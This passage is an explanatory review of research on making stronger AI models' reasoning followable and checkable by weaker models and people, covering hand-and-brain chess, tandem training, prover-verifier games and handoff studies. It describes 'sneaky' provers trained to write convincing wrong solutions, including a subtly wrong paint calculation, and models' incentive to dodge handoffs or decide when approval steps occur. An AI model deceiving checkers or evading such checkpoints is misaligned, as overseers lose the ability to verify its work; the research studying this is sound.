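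Like the human proxy in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked experiment, Maia doesn't adapt to its partner as a person would. Adapting could make a person a better junior than Maia, or a worse one if they guess the senior's plan wrong.

No published study appears to have paired people with the agents that Hamade and colleagues built. Some tests of humanlike chess programs with people, including one in *Maia-2* (2024), used the programs as opponents, so the players didn't have to continue the programs' plans. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of partnership, reported in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*. They had 21 members of a chess club, rated from 400 to 2200, play hand-and-brain chess with Maia set at 1500. On every turn, the person chose whether to name the piece or make the move. The participants knew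 their partner was an AI but not how strong it was.

The teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four against programs rated close to the person's own level. But people gave their partner middling ratings on scales from 0 to 6, averaging 3.0 for trust, 3.0 for how well its moves fitted theirs, 2.7 for satisfaction and 2.4 for how well they worked as a team. The satisfaction ratings varied so widely that some players probably weren't dissatisfied, although the paper describes them all as dissatisfied. Those who won rated the teamwork significantly higher than the others did, so the result probably affected how they saw their partner.

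In interviews, several players said they tried to work out what Maia intended. One asked, "why does it want me to move that piece?", and thought there might be a deeper reason. Another became convinced that it was making worse moves on purpose. Maia has no such plan, because it only predicts a likely human move. People can therefore still misjudge the intentions of a partner built to imitate them, at least when it communicates only by naming a piece or making a move. Nargund and colleagues did not compare Maia with an ordinary engine, so Maia may still have been easier to follow than Leela would have been.

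When they doubted Maia, some people also did what the compatible agents do and named pieces that left it few ways to go wrong. One player wanted to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". This gave the person more control over the game without Maia having to understand anything, and a senior can protect a junior in the same way.

A prediction test like the one that would suit Overcooked would also be fairly easy to run here, since the public can already play hand-and-brain chess with Maia on Maia Chess' *platform v0*. Researchers could have Leela play the senior in some games and a compatible agent in others, and ask players before each of their moves which move they thought the senior wanted.

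## Language models trained to hand over to a weaker model

The coin-flip format that Hamade and colleagues used in chess also works for text. West and colleagues use it in tandem training. Two language models write one answer to a maths problem, and a coin flip decides which model writes each word. A maths problem has no opponents to trick, so the senior model gains only when the pair reaches the right answer.

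### How the training works

Tandem training changes one part of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. Normally the model writes every attempt alone. Here, two models write it together:

1. Both models read the problem, and a coin flip picks which of them starts.
2. Each model reads everything written so far and proposes the next token (a word or part of a word). Only the proposal from the model in control goes into the answer.
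3. Whenever a new word is about to begin, another coin flip decides which model writes it.
4. A program checks the final answer, and the whole attempt counts as right or wrong, whichever model made the decisive step.
5. Training adjusts the senior to make successful attempts more likely. The junior stays frozen.

If the senior sets up a problem with a technique the junior doesn't know, the junior will soon have to write part of the working and will probably make a mistake. The attempt then fails, and the senior becomes less likely to start that way. Nobody has to tell the senior what the junior finds difficult. The handoffs are random, so the senior can't prepare for them.

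The training therefore rewards handoff robustness, which West and colleagues use to test whether the junior model can follow the senior's work. They call this a strong form of intelligibility because the junior has to help build the solution rather than interpret it afterwards.

It is also a weak form in one respect, because the senior can repair most mistakes almost at once. With a coin flip at every word, the junior keeps control for only two words on average, and fewer than one in 500 of its turns lasts ten words or more. A person who takes over from an AI, by contrast, may have to finish the job without it.

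### Grade-school arithmetic

West and colleagues presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Both models were versions of Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023. The senior model had extra training on these problems, and the junior was the general chat version.

The senior had learned from its training data to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, as in "$14 / $2 = «14/2=7» 7". The junior never used this notation, so the researchers could treat it as a kind of jargon and count exactly how often it appeared.

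The share of the senior's answers containing the notation fell from 99% before tandem training to zero within 20 updates. In a control run, the researchers trained the senior the same way but let it write every attempt alone, and the share stayed at 99%, so sharing the writing with the junior must have caused the change.

The senior solved 39% of the test problems before tandem training, 33% when the notation had disappeared, and about 30% later on. The junior solved 24%, so the senior had lost roughly nine points of its 15-point lead. West and colleagues describe the senior's accuracy as remaining above the junior's, which is true but obscures this loss.

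Tandem training probably wasn't the main cause of this loss. In the control run without a junior, accuracy also fell, from 40% to 34%. West and colleagues suspect the cause was their simple learning rule, which discarded failed attempts. Easy problems produce more successes, so the senior was increasingly learning from those. In extra runs, they kept the failures as examples of what to avoid and gave the junior's words less weight. Accuracy then stayed at around 40%, and the notation still disappeared.

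In the main runs, training made every word of a successful attempt more likely, including the half that the junior wrote. The senior was therefore learning to imitate the junior directly, which could have removed the notation even if the notation never caused the junior to make a mistake. In the extra runs, the junior's words counted a fifth as much as the senior's, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

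Dropping the notation also didn't necessarily make the answers easier for people to read, since most people could follow "14/2=7" in brackets. The change is better evidence that the senior model adapted to its partner than that it became clearer.

In other runs, the results depended heavily on the partner. West and colleagues paired the English-speaking senior with juniors prompted in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The senior still received its questions in English, but within 50 updates (80 for Bulgarian) it was answering in the junior's language. An English-speaking supervisor would have found the trained model harder to follow. With a French-speaking junior, the senior's accuracy also fell to 22–24% in the main runs, but it stayed above 30% with the improved learning rule.

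The researchers tested the trained senior alone. They also measured how well the pair worked together, but only when choosing settings for the extra runs. The main results therefore cover jargon and solo accuracy, not handoff robustness.

### Competition mathematics

Jiao and colleagues measured handoff robustness directly in June 2026, with a newer model and harder problems. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, as seniors on about 40,000 competition problems. One copy learned through ordinary GRPO, a standard method in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from how they compare. The other learned from tandem attempts, with the same reward and learning rule.

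They also removed the imitation by training the senior only on the words it wrote itself, so any change in its style must come from what happens to the shared answers.

The junior was a frozen copy of the senior from before the training, so it became the weaker model only because the senior improved. Jiao and colleagues chose this pairing so that training would focus on improving the senior without drift from its starting point, rather than on teaching it a new style. The junior was therefore weaker than the senior but not unfamiliar to it, which is closer to self-play than to cross-play in the terms used for Hanabi and Overcooked.

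The coin flip stayed at every word because, if control could change only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep it by never ending the sentence. A senior that makes fewer mistakes than its partner would win more often that way, so training would reward it for avoiding handoffs. Flipping a coin at every token would also prevent this, but it would cut words in half.

Even word-level flips left a loophole, because a long formula may contain no spaces and so trigger no flip. Jiao and colleagues therefore added a coin flip after 32 tokens without a new word.

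This loophole matters for oversight because a team reward gives a strong model no incentive to hand over control, and some incentive to avoid it when its partner is weaker. If the model can influence when handoffs happen, a designer has to block every way of delaying them. A similar loophole exists when an AI agent asks for human approval only "when a step is complete", since the agent may be able to decide what counts as a step.

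### Working out handoff robustness

For the main test, Jiao and colleagues lengthened the turns by having the two models alternate at every paragraph break, so each wrote a whole reasoning step before handing over. The senior was no longer being trained, so it could not learn to exploit the longer turns. The team used four sets of maths problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct.

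| Training | Senior alone | Senior and junior alternating | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% |
| Tandem | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% |

Handoff robustness is the second score divided by the first:

52.40 / 55.56 = 0.943

54.74 / 54.85 = 0.998

The ordinary senior's score drops by 3.16 percentage points when the junior writes half the steps, while the tandem senior's drops by 0.11. The tandem senior scores 0.71 points lower than the ordinary senior when working alone, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

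A small part of the better retention figure comes from that lower solo score. If the tandem senior had matched the ordinary one when working alone, its 54.74% with handoffs would have meant 98.5% retention. Retention is meaningful only alongside the solo score, since even the untrained model would retain everything when paired with its own copy, because nothing changes at a handoff.

The gain is also modest in absolute terms. The pair with the tandem senior solved 2.34 percentage points more problems than the pair with the ordinary senior, and each score has a standard error of more than two points. The comparison is more reliable than the standard errors alone would indicate, because both seniors were given the same problems. The handoff advantage reported in the paper's first version was significant in paired tests. The largest gap in that version was on the AIME, a difficult American math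 competition. With eight attempts per problem, the tandem pair solved 40 of 90 problems (44.4%) and the ordinary pair solved 34 (37.8%).

The tandem pair's lead was smaller when the models took turns at random instead of strictly alternating. With eight attempts, the tandem pair averaged 58.1% and the ordinary pair 56.5%. Real handoffs rarely follow a fixed pattern, so this smaller lead may be the better estimate of the benefit.

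The ordinary senior's 94.3% shows that ordinary training had done little damage to the partnership, so there was little for tandem training to repair. The method was motivated by concern about models whose reasoning has drifted much further, which this experiment did not include.

### How much the senior surprises the junior

Jiao and colleagues also measured how well the junior predicts the senior's text. The junior processes a solution from left to right and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its surprise at the actual token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to that token. The surprise is 0.11 for a token assigned 90% and 4.6 for a token assigned 1%. The average surprise over the whole solution is the junior's cross-entropy, and a lower value means the text is more predictable to the junior.

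The average was 0.129 for the ordinary senior and 0.118 for the tandem senior, a reduction of 8% to 9%. This means the junior typically gave the next token a probability of about 88% with ordinary training and 89% with tandem training.

A second measure compares the two models' predictions. At each token, it adds up the probability that both models place on the same options:

overlap = sum over tokens *v* of min(*p*_senior(*v*), *p*_junior(*v*))

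Suppose the senior assigns a probability of 70% to "so" as the next word and 30% to "hence", while the junior assigns 50% to each. The overlap is the sum of the lower probability for each word, which is 50% plus 30%, or 80%. In the experiment, average overlap rose from 95.69% with ordinary training to 97.19% with tandem training. Jiao and colleagues point out that this removes about 35% of the remaining gap, though that gap was only 4.31 percentage points to begin with.

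Text can be easy to predict simply because it is bland. To check for this, the researchers subtracted each senior's surprisal on its own text from the junior's surprisal on the same text. The tandem senior's advantage grew, so its text was easier for the junior in particular to predict.

The wording also changed, with the ordinary senior overusing headings, bold labels and dividing lines, and the tandem senior overusing phrases that connect one step to the next. These phrases might help people as well, since a missing connection between steps is a common reason people lose track of a proof. But people may also like headings, and nobody asked readers which version they found easier.

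Both measures treat every token alike, which is a serious limitation for oversight. Most of a solution consists of routine words and copied symbols that any model can predict. A supervisor cares about the few key steps in the argument, and a model could average 89% without predicting any of them. The measures also don't account for whether the text is correct. A familiar mistake may surprise a reader less than an unusual but correct step.

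### Stopping earlier, or penalising drift

Some of the improvement in predictability may have come from less training, since a model that trains for less time has less opportunity to drift from its starting point. Jiao and colleagues chose the version of each senior that performed best on separate problems, which meant 120 updates for the tandem senior and 200 for the ordinary one. They therefore also tested the ordinary senior at 120 updates.

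Jiao and colleagues also made a comparison with a more direct remedy, penalizing the senior whenever its predictions differ from the junior's. They tried a weak penalty and one a hundred times stronger. Developers often add this kind of penalty anyway to keep a model close to its starting point.

| Training | Senior alone | With handoffs | Share retained | Junior's average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
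| Ordinary, 200 updates | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary, 120 updates | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Ordinary, weak penalty | 55.24% | 52.09% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem, 120 updates | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

After 120 updates each, the ordinary senior was slightly easier for the junior to predict than the tandem senior. But tandem training reached a higher level of skill with text that was almost as predictable. In the handoff test, the tandem senior still led by about four points when both had the same amount of training.

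The weak penalty changed almost nothing. The strong penalty made the senior as predictable as stopping early did, but lowered its solo performance by more than five points. Under handoffs, the senior retained 98% of that reduced performance.

Jiao and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method can detect. Suppose the senior writes "hence" where the junior would have written "so". The penalty counts this against the senior, although the junior could continue well from either word. Suppose instead that the senior writes exactly what the junior would have written, but hands over at a point where the junior always makes a sign error. The penalty doesn't count this against the senior, but in tandem training the pair gets the wrong answer and receives no reward.

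This is good evidence that disagreement about words is a poor substitute for testing what a partner can do next, but it doesn't prove that every penalty would fail. The first version of the paper argued that no penalty strength could make up for the missing information, while the revised version draws a conclusion only about the two strengths tested. A strength between those two might have been a better compromise.

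Each update in tandem training took about 4.7 minutes, compared with 2.3 for ordinary training, because two models have to run at every step. Tandem training needed fewer updates, so the difference in total time was smaller, with the whole run taking 9.4 hours instead of 7.8.

### Juniors of other sizes

A supervisor won't be an earlier copy of the model, so it matters whether the benefits extend to other partners. In the first version of their paper, Jiao and colleagues paired the trained seniors with two smaller models from the same Qwen3 family. The table averages the results over three sets of problems, again with four attempts at each. The original junior's scores differ slightly from those above because the revised version added a fourth set.

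| Junior | Handoff score, ordinary senior | Handoff score, tandem senior | Junior's surprise, ordinary senior | Junior's surprise, tandem senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 44.9% | 48.4% | 0.493 | 0.497 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 48.8% | 50.1% | 0.435 | 0.433 |
| 4 billion (training partner) | 49.3% | 52.1% | 0.132 | 0.122 |

Some of the handoff advantage carried over, but unevenly. On one set of problems, the pair with the 1.7-billion-parameter junior did slightly worse with the tandem senior. Jiao and colleagues warn against taking these results as evidence that the benefit generalises broadly.

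The improvement in predictability did not carry over to the smaller juniors, which predicted the tandem senior's text about as well as the ordinary senior's. The senior had become easier to predict for the model it trained with, but not for weaker readers in general. Since even a model closely related to the junior didn't benefit, there is little reason to assume that a person would.

The table also gives a reason to doubt that good teamwork depends on the junior predicting what the senior will do. The smallest junior assigned the tandem senior's next token a typical probability of about 61%, compared with 89% for the original junior. Yet replacing the original junior with the smallest one lowered the pair's score by less than four points. The senior probably did much of the difficult work itself or corrected its small partner's mistakes.

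### Continuing without understanding

Jiao and colleagues concede that the pair's success in the main test doesn't show that the junior understood what the senior wrote. Experiments with ordinary models give reason for this caution. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested how well models build on reasoning they did not write. They picked problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, gave it the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning, and let it finish alone.

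Even with correct help from a stronger model, none of the ten models in this test solved more than 9.2% of the maths problems that were hard for all of them. On each model's own list of hard problems, the best result was 35%. Such help therefore often fails to take a weaker model beyond problems it could almost solve alone. When a pair solves a hard problem by taking turns, the stronger model's later turns may be why they succeed.

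The programming results were better, at up to 47.3% on the problems the models shared. But Li and Goyal found that most of the borrowed reasoning already contained the answer. A model can finish such a solution by recognising the answer and copying it, even if it doesn't follow how the stronger model found it.

The amount of work left to do also affects the result, even when the model taking over is no better at the task. *Reasoning Relay*, a 2025 study of models that finish each other's solutions, had a small version of Google's Gemma 3 complete maths solutions started by a larger version. The small model's accuracy was 42% when it took over about a quarter of the way through and 50% when it took over halfway.

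A fairer test of tandem training would use Li and Goyal's method to compare a tandem-trained senior with an ordinary one. The junior would receive the start of a solution from one of them, cut off before the answer appears, and would have to finish it alone. If the junior correctly finished more of the tandem-trained senior's solutions, this would be much better evidence that the senior's reasoning had become usable. No published work appears to have tried this.

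Taking turns also tests how the senior model responds to its partner, which matters if a person wants to correct a model while it is reasoning. In their second test, Li and Goyal interrupted a model's correct solution with part of its reasoning about a different question. The model had to ignore the interruption and return to the problem. On problems that all 15 models could solve, AM-Thinking-32B, the best at maths, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weaker models, recovered 98.4% of the time.

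Strong models can therefore be easy to derail, which is a reason to train them with partners. But a model passes this test by ignoring what someone else has written. A senior that learns to succeed with an unreliable junior may also learn to ignore others' input, and a supervisor's correction would then have little effect. An experiment could check this by inserting correct and incorrect suggestions into the senior's reasoning and counting how often it accepts each. A good partner should be able to accept the correct suggestions and reject the incorrect ones.

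### Handing over longer jobs

A model that takes over a maths solution can see all the work that matters. A coding agent, however, may leave behind edited files, failed tests and plans that it never wrote down. Developers already switch between stronger and cheaper models partway through coding jobs to save money. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports that the value of continuing another model's work depends on whether the weaker or the stronger model goes first, so results from one direction may not apply to the other.

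*AgentBaton* (2026) also compares ways of passing the record of the work to the weaker model. When the stronger model was GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3, the weaker model usually did better with the record placed directly in its context than with a log file. This did not hold for all the stronger models. The researchers suspect this is partly because GPT-5.6 Sol does not reveal its full reasoning, so its record contained less for the weaker model to use.

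If they are right, training a model to reason in a way that others can continue helps only if those others can read the reasoning. Several leading companies hide their models' reasoning from customers, so a person taking over from such a model would have to work from its actions and whatever summary it provides.

None of the models in these two studies had tandem training, so the results show how handoffs work with models as developers build them now. The same tests could measure whether tandem training improves handoffs outside maths.

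### Larger models and unfamiliar partners

In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest related experiment, but they designed it to help stronger models rather than weaker ones. They trained a model by having it take turns reasoning with a frozen copy of itself, much as Jiao and colleagues did. The frozen copy always wrote the final answer. After training, they replaced the copy with a stronger model that had not been used in training.

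The model they trained, Inkling-Small, has 276 billion parameters in total, nearly 70 times as many as Jiao's senior. They tested it on 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Kimi K2.6, from a different developer, solved 11.5 percentage points more of the puzzles with Inkling-Small's help than alone. Another unfamiliar model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, improved by 5.2 or 17.7 points depending on its settings.

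These results suggest that a model trained with a copy of itself can learn habits that also suit other partners. Jiao's results for smaller juniors are less encouraging, and the difference may be that a stronger partner can make sense of almost any useful hint. The joint procedure also helped the stronger model by stopping the reasoning at a limit and asking for an answer, whereas a model working alone had to reach its answer unprompted. This may explain some of the improvement.

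Smaller experiments in *Allspark* separate the effect of the training from that of the procedure. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters solved 96.9% of a set of maths problems alone. It solved 93.0% with an untrained smaller model, 89.8% with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and 96.1% with one trained by taking turns. Ordinary training seems to have made the smaller model a worse partner, and training in turns avoided this. Each figure comes from 128 problems, so the drop from 93.0% to 89.8% is only four problems.

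No published study appears to have repeated Jiao's experiment independently, trained a much larger senior to work with weaker juniors, or used a varied group of juniors in training. West and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues both suggest using a varied group. A senior trained with juniors of different abilities, styles and languages could not rely on the habits of any one of them. Strouse and colleagues trained their Overcooked agent with 96 partners for the same reason.

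### No person has taken over

No person took a turn in any of these experiments. People could not realistically serve as the junior during training, because 120 updates at the batch sizes in the first version of Jiao's paper would require about 15,000 shared solutions, and a person would have to write roughly every second word of each one.

A human proxy could take the person's place, as Maia did in chess. But Maia learned from records of games played by people at each skill level, and no similar record exists of how people work through maths problems. Jiao and colleagues consider the lack of such proxies the main obstacle to training for handoffs to people. An ordinary small model would be a doubtful substitute, since the chess agents failed with a junior of matching strength but a different style.

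Testing with people would be much easier than training with them. Once both seniors exist, volunteers could alternate whole reasoning steps with each, or finish solutions the seniors had started. A few hundred solutions might be enough to detect a large difference. Researchers should also ask the volunteers to explain the senior's last step before they continue, because someone could finish a solution correctly without understanding that step.

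## Whether weaker readers can follow and check a stronger model's reasoning

A person or a weaker model can continue a stronger model's reasoning (as the juniors did in tandem training), use it to help reach their own answer, or judge whether it is correct. An overseer mostly needs to judge correctness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes and unauthorised actions among the things overseers may need to detect.

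A reader can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose an AI fills in a tax return and uses the wrong rate on line 3. One clerk takes over at line 4, continues easily and arrives at the wrong total. Another notices the wrong rate but doesn't know how to finish the return. The second clerk would be a poor partner but a good overseer. A third might copy the total from the bottom of the page, getting help from the return without following or checking any of it.

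### Training a model to convince a small checker

Prover-verifier training directly trains a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. In the main runs, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute.

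The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it tries to write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. The aim is a verifier and a helpful prover that meet two conditions:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

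Completeness alone would be worth little, since a verifier that accepts everything can achieve it with any accurate prover.

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds. They train the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover in both roles. A solution that fits its role earns the verifier's score relative to other attempts at the same problem, and a solution that doesn't fit loses that amount. Any attempt with a below-average score gets −1.
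3. The next round starts again from fresh copies of both models, but the verifier's training data now includes the latest attempts at deception.

For example, suppose a correct solution and an incorrect one both score 0.8 above average. The helpful prover would earn 0.8 for the correct solution and lose 0.8 for the incorrect one, and the sneaky prover would do the reverse.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this game, the stable outcomes are exactly those that satisfy both conditions. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function and always responds perfectly to the verifier, and neither is guaranteed for real models.

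In the experiments, the deceptions became subtler. Early in one round, a wrong solution to a problem about lemonade sales included speculation about the seller's relatives and the workings of fate. A later wrong solution was much harder to fault. In that problem, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution sets out each step in order but gives 1150/400 as 3.25, so the flatmates buy four gallons and pay $100 each. The correct result is 2.875, so they need only three gallons and should pay $75 each. Both solutions received high scores from the verifier in use at the time.

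The verifiers also improved. When the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them, the later verifiers generally took longer to fool. After the first round, no attack on a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size succeeded within the training time allowed.

But the method worked only for some sizes of verifier. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the prover's solutions became repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. Nobody knows where a human reader would fall in this range.

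### The test with people

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It began to solve each problem in several ways at once. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

They then asked 75 paid contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, within 45 seconds each. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training and didn't learn whether their judgments were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than guessing.

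People became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the prover trained only for correctness. With the helpful prover from the two-role training, they became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they could judge its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had been trained on human-written maths, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. The training therefore kept solutions about as easy to check as ordinary written maths while the prover improved, but it didn't make them easier to check.

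Training the prover to be checkable also lowered its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the checkable prover scored about 60% on Kirchner's maths problems, while the prover trained only for correctness scored about 80%. Researchers call this loss the "legibility tax".

This is still the most relevant human evidence on training for weaker readers, because people had to judge whether solutions were correct instead of rating how clear they felt. However, the incorrect solutions in the main test were ordinary mistakes. Only ten people, in an earlier pilot, saw the sneaky prover's solutions, and they had a minute for each. Their accuracy fell from round to round, which could mean that flaws become better at fooling people as they become better at fooling a small model. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month,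 and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

The time limit matters too. With five minutes and a calculator, most adults would probably find the error in the paint problem. An overseer reading thousands of lines of an AI agent's work may have less than 45 seconds for each step.

### Leaving the solver alone and training a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem in any way it can and a second rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee built such a system by training a solver only for correctness, freezing it, and then training a translator in two roles, much like Kirchner's prover. The faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution so that it convinces a smaller verifier, and the sneaky translator writes a convincing case for a wrong answer.

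Both the solver and the translator were versions of Llama-2-7b, as in West and colleagues' experiments, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

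The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy. But the comparison with the single model probably exaggerates the benefit, because that model had to write its polished solution without working the problem out first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its poor score. The single model also lost about 35 points, much more than the loss of about 20 in Kirchner's experiment.

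The evidence that the translations are easier to check is much weaker. The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing falsehoods in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had probably become more robust. Kim and Lee also observed that the faithful translations became shorter and better structured, but they judged readability by looking at samples and ran no test with people.

They call a translation faithful if it ends with the same final answer as the original, which 99.8% of the test translations did. This is a very weak standard. If the solver guessed the answer, or found it in a file it should not have opened, the translator could still write a correct derivation of it. A reader could then confirm the answer but would learn nothing about the guess or the file. That may be fine for checking homework, but an overseer often needs to know what the system did to get its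 result.

A faithful translator also has to present the solver's wrong answers, which it gave on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee say in their proof that the faithful translator is then also trying to trick the verifier. The reward they used in practice reduces this incentive without removing it. When the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that scores above its group's average loses more points the higher it scores. But any translation below the average loses 2 points, and with four attempts in a group, none can score high enough to lose that much. So the translator always loses fewer points for a convincing translation of a wrong answer than for an unconvincing one.

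There is still a good argument for translators. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model's reasoning to look good may encourage the model to hide its intentions there. A translator leaves the original reasoning unchanged, so an overseer who doubts the translation can go back to the original, if someone can still read it.

### What weaker models gain from stronger models' reasoning

Most reasoning models have not been trained to write for weaker readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful such reasoning is to weaker models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. They then gave the first part of each piece to two small models, with about one and four billion parameters,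 which tried to finish the problem.

The researchers varied how much the small models saw, from the first 2% of the reasoning to all of it, and averaged the results:

transfer utility = average over *x* of the small models' accuracy after the first *x*% of the reasoning

For example, if a small model solves 20% of the problems after reading a quarter of a stronger model's reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after all of it, the average over these four points is 50%. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the stronger models had solved, so harder problems didn't lower any one model's score.

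This score does not separate continuing a solution from merely taking help from it, since a small model may find the answer in the text and copy it. To limit this, the researchers recalculated the scores using only text in which the correct answer had not yet appeared, and the rankings stayed similar. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), another study of weaker models that receive stronger models' reasoning, separates the two more directly by either requiring the weaker model to answer at once or letting it continue reasoning.

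Some of the rankings from Roytburg's study were as follows.

| Model | Problems solved | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues' results give little reason to believe that capable models must be hard for weaker ones to follow, though some are. The paper concludes that the most accurate models' reasoning is among the least useful to weaker models. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most accurate and also among the most useful. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the correlation based on the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance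 with so few models.

Length was more strongly correlated with usefulness, and models that wrote more tended to help the small models more (a correlation of 0.68). OpenReasoning-32B used more than eight times as many tokens as Gemma-3-12B. People may not benefit in the same way. Kirchner's contractors had only 45 seconds and did worse as solutions became longer and stranger.

### When continuing predicts checking

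Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reasoning that helps a weak model finish a problem is easier for a weak model to check. Small models judged whether solutions were correct. Some of the wrong solutions were the stronger models' own failures. In others, a larger model had inserted an error halfway through and carried it to the end.

In maths, when a strong model had higher transfer utility, the small judges raised fewer false alarms about its solutions and caught more of its errors. In the logic puzzles with inserted errors, higher transfer utility again meant fewer false alarms, but the main judge caught no more of the errors, so an overseer would be no safer with such a system.

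In science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that a small model can check algebra from the text alone but needs to know chemistry to check a claim about it. A human supervisor would have the same difficulty outside their own field, however clearly the AI writes.

These are correlations across a dozen models, and Roytburg and colleagues note that they haven't shown that raising transfer utility would make reasoning easier to check. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about using handoff success as a proxy for oversight, since most of the handoff tests with language models used maths, where continuing reasoning and checking it seem most closely related.

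Ordinary training is unlikely to improve transfer utility by accident. On problems that every model had solved, transfer utility had almost no relationship to scores from reward models, which developers use to grade a model's output during training.

### Capable alone, poor together

Models that solve a problem together face a further difficulty, because each has to understand what the other means as they go. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. In the collaborative version, two models each saw a copy with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The models could write to each other however they liked, but they had to agree on each move.

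The score is roughly the share of the route the pair completed, so 1 means they reached the goal. Most models could solve at least part of the mazes alone, and half were nearly perfect when they could see the whole maze. Some did worse when they had to combine two half-maps alone, and nearly all did worse still when they worked with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

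The models often didn't establish what their words meant. In one exchange between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row and then column while the other read them as column and then row. Their messages were easy to read, but neither copy noticed the misunderstanding at first because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which look the same either way.

When Davidson and colleagues paired strong models with weaker ones from the same developer, the pairs did worse than two copies of the strong model, even though the strong model could veto any bad move. Which model wrote first also mattered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 wrote first, it defined the coordinates, described what it could see and asked for what was missing. When it wrote second, it partly copied its partner's looser style and planned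 only a step or two ahead.

A single opening message from o3 improved a game that two weaker models then played by themselves. Bringing o3 in later to rescue a struggling pair was less effective, and it helped less the longer the pair had played.

Davidson and colleagues point out that people usually speak first when they work with an AI. If a strong model copies the style of whoever begins, a vague request may lead it to write vaguer reasoning than it otherwise would, which would be harder for the supervisor to check. Having the AI start each job by defining its terms and stating what it knows could reduce this risk. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have coordinated far better in other games, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

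*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used the same mazes to study how partners should express doubt. It compared models that named only their preferred move with models that gave a probability for each possible move. In a simplified mathematical example, two partners who exchange only their preferred choice, without showing how close the decision was, end up with the wrong one a quarter of the time, while partners who exchange exact probabilities can always find the best one.

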